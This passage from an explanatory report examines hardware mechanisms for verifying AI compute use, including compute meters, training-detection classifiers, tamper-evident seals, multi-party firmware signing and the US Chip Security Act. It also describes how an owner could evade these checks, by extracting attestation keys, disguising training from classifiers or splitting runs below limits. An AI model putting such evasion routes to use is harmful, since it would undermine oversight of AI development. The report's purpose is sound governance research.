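Each approach needs someone to maintain a list of what is permitted, or at least a description of normal use. A console manufacturer signs finished games, but AI researchers compile new GPU code every day. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can also generate kernels while a program is running, before anyone can approve them.

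If a company has 200 researchers who each compile ten new kernels a day, reviewing every kernel for ten minutes would take about 42 full-time reviewers. Automatic approval would be faster, but the software would have to detect a prohibited training run from small pieces of its code.

Choosing who keeps the list is just as difficult. If the owner signs the kernels, the signatures give the verifier no assurance. If a regulator signs them, it would see some of the company's most valuable code and could delay the company's research. NVIDIA could sign its own libraries, but customers' kernels would still need another signer. The rates of change in the table are rough estimates.

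| Approach | What needs updating | Who could update it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the virtual machine | Approved images | The owner, with an outside reviewer | Monthly for inference; daily for research |
| Signed programs | Approved kernels | A regulator or reviewer who can read the code | Daily, or even during a run |
| Path tracing | Maps of permitted paths | The same reviewer, using automated tools | Whenever a kernel changes |
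| Guarantee processor | Rules about computation | Several parties acting together | A few times a year |
| Timing and power measurements | Expected timings and trained classifiers | The verifier | With each new GPU model or disguise |

Lists of approved programs are practical for servers that only run finished models. For research, the verifier needs a rule that stays the same when the code changes. The simplest such rule is a limit on the amount of computation.

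### Certifying only the meter

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which a chip would measure its own activity, for instance by counting clock cycles, and sign the total with a key unique to that chip. A related mechanism would stop the chip when its licence runs out after a set amount of computation. The regulator would keep one number per licence and would not need to see the kernels the chip runs.

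*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the limit into thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, so that an attacker couldn't defeat it by disabling one. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together, the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

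A meter suits the approved-mode approach because it resembles an HSM much more than a GPU does. It does one job and offers a handful of services, such as reporting the total, signing it and accepting a new licence. Its firmware would rarely need to change when researchers wrote new kernels or NVIDIA updated the driver. In approved mode, the meter would run continuously and nobody could reset it. Turning it off would erase its signing key, much as changing policy 12 erases a Luna HSM.

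FIPS 140-3 alone would not be enough, because the laboratory would test the signature and the protection of the key, but the standard doesn't require it to check whether the reported total is correct. The verifier would need an extra requirement, perhaps in a Common Criteria protection profile, that the laboratory run jobs of known size and compare the readings with those sizes, much as a known-answer test checks encryption.

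The H100 already has counters that could supply the readings for a certified meter. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Confidential-computing mode blocks outside access to the counters, so a certified meter would need its own protected connection and should release only signed totals.

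A total measures how much a GPU computed, but not what the computation was for. Suppose each H100 in the hall averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together, the GPUs would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 72 days. That is the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The total would be the same whether the GPUs had trained one large model or answered customers' questions.

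Other signed readings can help a verifier detect training. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings from the GPU once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, and their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when someone who had studied the classifier disguised the training in unfamiliar ways. The false-positive rate was 3.06%, so if all 4,000 GPUs were doing permitted inference, the classifier would flag about 122 of them in any 30-second window. The verifier should investigate only GPUs that the classifier flags repeatedly, although some honest workloads may still trigger the classifier every time.

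These results are of little use if the owner can forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected path from the sensors, signed reports that nobody can replay, and secure boot for the monitoring software. The sensor path and the signing key are good candidates for certification. The classifier should run on the verifier's computer, because retraining it to detect a new way of disguising programs would otherwise mean revalidating the module. This would require the owner to let the readings leave the building.

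Adding up the operations in one training run across many GPUs takes more care, because some can be counted twice. If one GPU performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends its own result back, a simple running total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each device keep a separate count for every GPU that contributed to its data and pass the whole list on with its results. For a million GPUs, the list would be about 30 megabytes.

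An owner could still stop a run just below the limit, save the model and reload it later as "new" data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a waiting period before unexplained data can enter the system. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

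## When the owner, manufacturer or certifying state is not trusted

A bank that buys an HSM wants it to be secure, so it makes sense for the bank's own staff to inspect the epoxy every month. A verifier who doubts the owner can't leave inspections to the owner's staff. The checks described so far can catch an owner who switches modes overnight, but they still rely on each GPU to keep its signing key secret from that owner, and on NVIDIA to sign only trustworthy firmware. They also assume that everyone involved accepts the work of laboratories that the US and Canadian governments oversee.

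### An owner with years of physical access

The H100's certificate is at Level 2, so tampering should leave visible signs. These signs help a company that receives a card by courier, because someone will look at the card when it arrives. They are much less useful against an owner who can open a card and may not see an inspector for a year. An owner with 4,000 cards can also afford to ruin a few dozen while learning to tamper without leaving signs.

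NVIDIA designed confidential-computing mode mainly for cloud customers who worry about the host's software, so it doesn't fill this gap. A RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, quoted by Ansari, found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have used physical attacks to extract attestation keys from commercial processors. An owner with a GPU's attestation key could sign a report listing approved firmware, whatever the GPU was running.

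The damage from one stolen key depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine NVIDIA GPU, the owner could use one key to sign reports for the whole hall. If the verifier has a list of 4,000 device identifiers and expects a separate report from each, the owner needs the key of every GPU that runs something prohibited. This makes large-scale cheating much more expensive. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one.

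Copying a powerful model out of the protected system might require only one compromised device, whereas hiding the development of a new model would require a large number, according to Aarne and Petrie (2025) in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion to their report on flexHEG's design.

The card would have to meet stricter requirements to be certified at Level 3 or 4. At Level 4, the module has to detect and respond to an attack from any direction. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

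Heat makes it hard to give a GPU the same protection. An nShield 5s can sit in solid epoxy, but an NVIDIA B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. One that surrounds the cooler has to let heat out, and any opening for air or liquid is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metallised foam, which leaves no straight path to the inside. Another option is to seal a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and transfer its heat through the wall.

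Repairs are just as awkward, because nobody may open the enclosure to replace a broken part. If 5% of GPUs need a repair each year, a sealed server with eight GPUs has a 34% chance of needing at least one repair in its first year, and a sealed rack of 72 has a 98% chance. The manufacturer could include spare GPUs so that the unit keeps working after a few failures. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

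The response to tampering also has to change, because a GPU that has erased its keys can still compute. The flexHEG designs therefore include ways to disable the accelerator permanently, such as a destructive voltage surge. The sensors would need a battery so that they kept working when the card was unplugged. False alarms would be expensive because each one would permanently disable a working GPU. At a rate of one false alarm per thousand GPUs a year, the hall would lose four GPUs annually.

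### Seals, cameras and inspections

The alternative is tamper evidence, which does not stop an owner from opening a card but makes sure that somebody notices. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking what accelerators have done. A guarantee about future use needs the stronger design, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal. Ansari also recommends tamper evidence for treaties, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals, cameras and accounting records to monitor nuclear material.

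In the hall, this could work as follows:

1. Before installation, an inspector photographs each card and attaches a tag that is very hard to copy. US laboratories developed such tags for arms control by setting reflective particles in clear plastic, which gives each tag a random pattern.
2. The inspector seals the servers, and cameras that the owner doesn't control watch the racks.
3. Each GPU records when it loses power, and the owner has to explain the gaps.
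4. Inspectors arrive unannounced, choose GPUs at random and compare the tags and seals with the photographs. They send a few cards to a laboratory that takes them apart.
5. Broken GPUs go to a trusted facility for destruction, so they can't return with altered parts.

Aarne and Petrie propose most of these measures, including the power records, for flexHEG devices. The tags, seals and cameras could also protect H100s that are already installed, although they wouldn't reveal anything the owner did before the first inspection.

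Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could defeat seals across a large fraction of a data centre without being noticed. If a random check includes an altered GPU, the inspector still has to recognise the tampering.

Routine repairs would create most of the work. If ten servers were under repair at any time and each repair took a week, technicians would break the seals on about 520 servers a year, and inspectors would have to reseal each one. At that rate, the verifier would need someone on site permanently. Better hardware might eventually reduce this work, but O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced owners, possibly including states, as an open problem.

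### A manufacturer that signs unreviewed firmware

Someone with NVIDIA's firmware signing keys could do at least as much as someone with physical access to the GPU, and would leave no physical marks. They could sign an image that misreports the GPU's workload, and secure boot would accept it. A government might compel NVIDIA to do this, or a thief might steal the key. Attestation wouldn't reveal the change if NVIDIA also published reference values for the altered image.

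Multi-party signing would take this power away from any single company. The GPU would store several public keys and run an image only if it carried signatures from enough of the matching private keys. For example, it might require signatures from two of three parties: the manufacturer, an outside reviewer and the verifier. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG updates to work this way, with different approvers for different kinds of update. Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, already allows a second signature from the device's owner alongside the vendor's.

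NVIDIA could update the FSP, the GPU's security processor, to require a second signature on GSP firmware, but a later FSP update could remove that requirement. A lasting requirement would have to be in the boot ROM or in fuses, where the manufacturer can't change it, so in practice it would need a new chip.

If two of three signatures are enough to approve a firmware image, the manufacturer and a reviewer it pays could approve a bad one together. Requiring all three prevents this but lets any one signer block an urgent security fix. Rival governments would probably insist on a veto anyway, so they should agree in advance what happens to GPUs waiting for a disputed patch.

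A public log is easier to introduce because the chip doesn't have to change. The manufacturer adds the hash of every image it signs to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being detected. Most logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the entire list. Proving that an image is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384. The verifier rejects any GPU that reports firmware missing from the log.

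Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its customers' devices. Apple publishes the software images and logs their measurements, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that attest to software in the log.

A log makes harmful firmware much harder to hide, though it doesn't stop a manufacturer from signing it. Without a log, the manufacturer could sign a special image for one customer and give only that customer's inspector a matching reference file. Several independent organisations have to monitor the log and compare its top hash, or its operator could show different lists to different people. Someone also has to review the entries.

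Neither method protects the keys that identify the GPUs. A dishonest manufacturer could issue a valid certificate for a key that isn't in any GPU and use that key to sign any report. For flexHEG devices, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party observing production publish its own table of device keys, so that others can look for discrepancies.

Independent builds would show whether a logged image came from the source code reviewers had read. This can be difficult even when the manufacturer agrees to help, as Britain found with Huawei. In 2010, the Chinese company opened and funded a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. A board led by British officials later oversaw the centre. The staff could read the source code, but for years they couldn't confirm in general that it matched the software in use, because Huawei's build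 process wasn't repeatable. In 2019, the board reported that it could give only limited assurance. A rival state that wanted to review NVIDIA's firmware should therefore demand a repeatable build before it starts reading the source code.

The manufacturer could also hide a change in the chip itself, which no firmware review would find. Aarne and Petrie propose continuous observation of the factory, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and detailed physical examination of about one in 1,000 finished devices. Examining that share gives a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if 1,000 were altered, but only a 4% chance if 40 were. Allocating devices to customers at random helps with small batches of altered devices, because the manufacturer can't choose who receives them.

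### States that don't accept each other's laboratories

A single FIPS 140-3 validation serves both the US and Canada. Laboratories in other countries can obtain accreditation, but the US and Canadian governments make the final decision on each validation. Other countries and private buyers can choose to use the results, and many private buyers do. Japan runs its own validation programme based on the same ISO/IEC standard as FIPS 140-3.

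Common Criteria certificates are recognised much more widely. More than 30 countries belong to the recognition arrangement, but since 2014 it has generally covered only evaluations up to EAL2 or those that follow a protection profile the members developed together. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS certificate is at EAL4+, so the arrangement requires other members to recognise only the part up to EAL2, plus the procedures for fixing flaws. This excludes the more demanding search for vulnerabilities, which made the certificate attractive as a model for GPU firmware. European countries recognise one another's certificates at higher levels under separate agreements.

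China is not a member of the Common Criteria arrangement. Its State Cryptography Administration oversees a separate system for commercial cryptography, with Chinese laboratories and Chinese algorithms such as SM2 for signatures and SM4 for encryption. China's standard for cryptographic modules, GM/T 0028, closely follows the 2012 ISO/IEC standard and has the same four levels. But China and the United States approve different algorithms, so a GPU in approved mode under American rules could fail to qualify under Chinese ones.

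A GPU that supported both sets of algorithms could in principle pass in both countries, but this would not make either country trust the other's findings. Even the standards may not be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, in 2006 and dropped it in 2014. Between those years, a validated module could use it in approved mode and its certificate would still have been correct.

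Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design a security processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then be much less useful to an attacker, because the other processor's output would also have to match. Aarne and Petrie hope that duplication would raise the overhead from perhaps 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

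### Certification and authentication in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have studied a similar problem for decades. An inspector measuring a warhead needs to know that the equipment's readings are genuine, and the host needs to know that the equipment won't cause an explosion or reveal the weapon's design. Arms-control specialists call the host's check *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication*. A FIPS certificate provides neither for a treaty, because the laboratory works for the vendor and checks conformance to a standard.

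In 2007, Britain and Norway began joint research on verifying warhead dismantlement. In June 2009 they held an exercise in Norway with their roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without them that sent inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the weapon's nuclear material. The inspectors used seals, tags, cameras and radiation measurements to track the mock weapon through dismantlement, while the hosts controlled where they could go and what they could see.

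The two countries also developed an information barrier together, because neither would trust a device that the other had built alone. A radiation detector produces a detailed spectrum that could reveal secrets about a real weapon, so the barrier analyses the spectrum internally and shows only a green or red light.

The initiative found that managed access could let inspectors follow the process while the host protected sensitive information. Trust in the equipment remained harder to establish. Seals could show that the object hadn't changed since the inspectors first saw it, but evidence that it was a real weapon depended on the measurement, and therefore on the barrier. The teams kept working on the barrier after the exercise.

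One common proposal for authentication is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose which ones to use and which to take home and dismantle. A verifier could do the same with a power monitor or compute meter for the data centre. Suppose the owner supplies 20 monitors and has rigged two of them. If the verifier examines ten at random, there is a 76% chance that they include at least one rigged monitor. The owner can inspect the design beforehand to check that it doesn't leak model weights.

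The method works best for simple equipment. Specialists from both sides might be able to understand every part of a detector with two lights, but they couldn't do the same for an H100. This strengthens the case for a small separate meter or guarantee processor.

### What governance proposals require of certification

Proposals for hardware-based AI governance need much more from certification than FIPS 140-3 provides. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which introduces the flexHEG design, calls for devices that are fully open source, auditable and able to resist tampering by states, but says that early versions may have to compromise on security.

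| Requirement | Proposed in | What FIPS 140-3 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Every party can audit the design | *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | A public security policy; the source code goes to the laboratory |
| Tampering by the owner leaves evidence | Ansari | Tests of the design's physical protection, but no later inspections |
| Several parties approve each update | Petrie and Aarne | A check of the vendor's signature |
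| Someone checks that factories build the approved design | Aarne and Petrie | Tests of the samples that the vendor submits |
| A registry tracks every device until its destruction | Aarne and Petrie | No registry of individual devices |

The RAND report that Ansari summarises describes another mechanism, offline licensing, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A laboratory would have to test whether the owner can bypass the limit. Customers would also want evidence that the licensing authority can't abuse it. Ansari expects many countries to reject any system that lets a foreign government disable their chips, and points out that the IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants.

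Aarne and Petrie would give much of the work to a new international body. The body would start with an interim standard based on existing technology and later replace it with one that every major participant had helped review or design. National intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres, which certificates for registered devices cannot reveal.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The 4,000 H100s in the hall would probably be obsolete by then. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips in the meantime, which should be fairly complete because a few companies own most of them.

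### US chip-security legislation

Congress is considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop advanced chips from reaching countries such as China through smuggling or resale. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill.

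Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. The broad definition includes regular audits at the customer's site, location checks that measure a chip's response to trusted servers, and "attestations" by American companies or others that the Secretary considers reliable. An attestation here is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a signed report from a GPU, and it contains no evidence about firmware.

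The text doesn't require anyone to certify firmware or lock an accelerator's settings. It also says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Its requirements don't apply to chips in the United States.

Certification could become relevant later. The Secretary would have to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering, within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. Each assessment would estimate the cost of defeating these methods on a large scale. That estimate is more useful to a verifier than knowing whether a device meets a fixed physical security level, because the verifier can compare it with what an owner would gain by cheating.

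The government would rely heavily on companies to do the checking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time government employees to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, and would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. A separate bill could bring in information from insiders by rewarding whistleblowers who report illegal exports. The Senate has passed this programme, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

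The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill.

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the US, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The requirement makes it harder for those customers to leave servers out of the records, which was a weakness of the service when it was optional.

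A tool that reassures the US government can alarm the Chinese government. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Aarne and Petrie note that a mechanism for enforcing one country's export controls doesn't need international trust to work. A treaty does need that trust, and China would have little reason to accept Fleet Intelligence reports as evidence about American data centres, or to let the same software report on Chinese ones.
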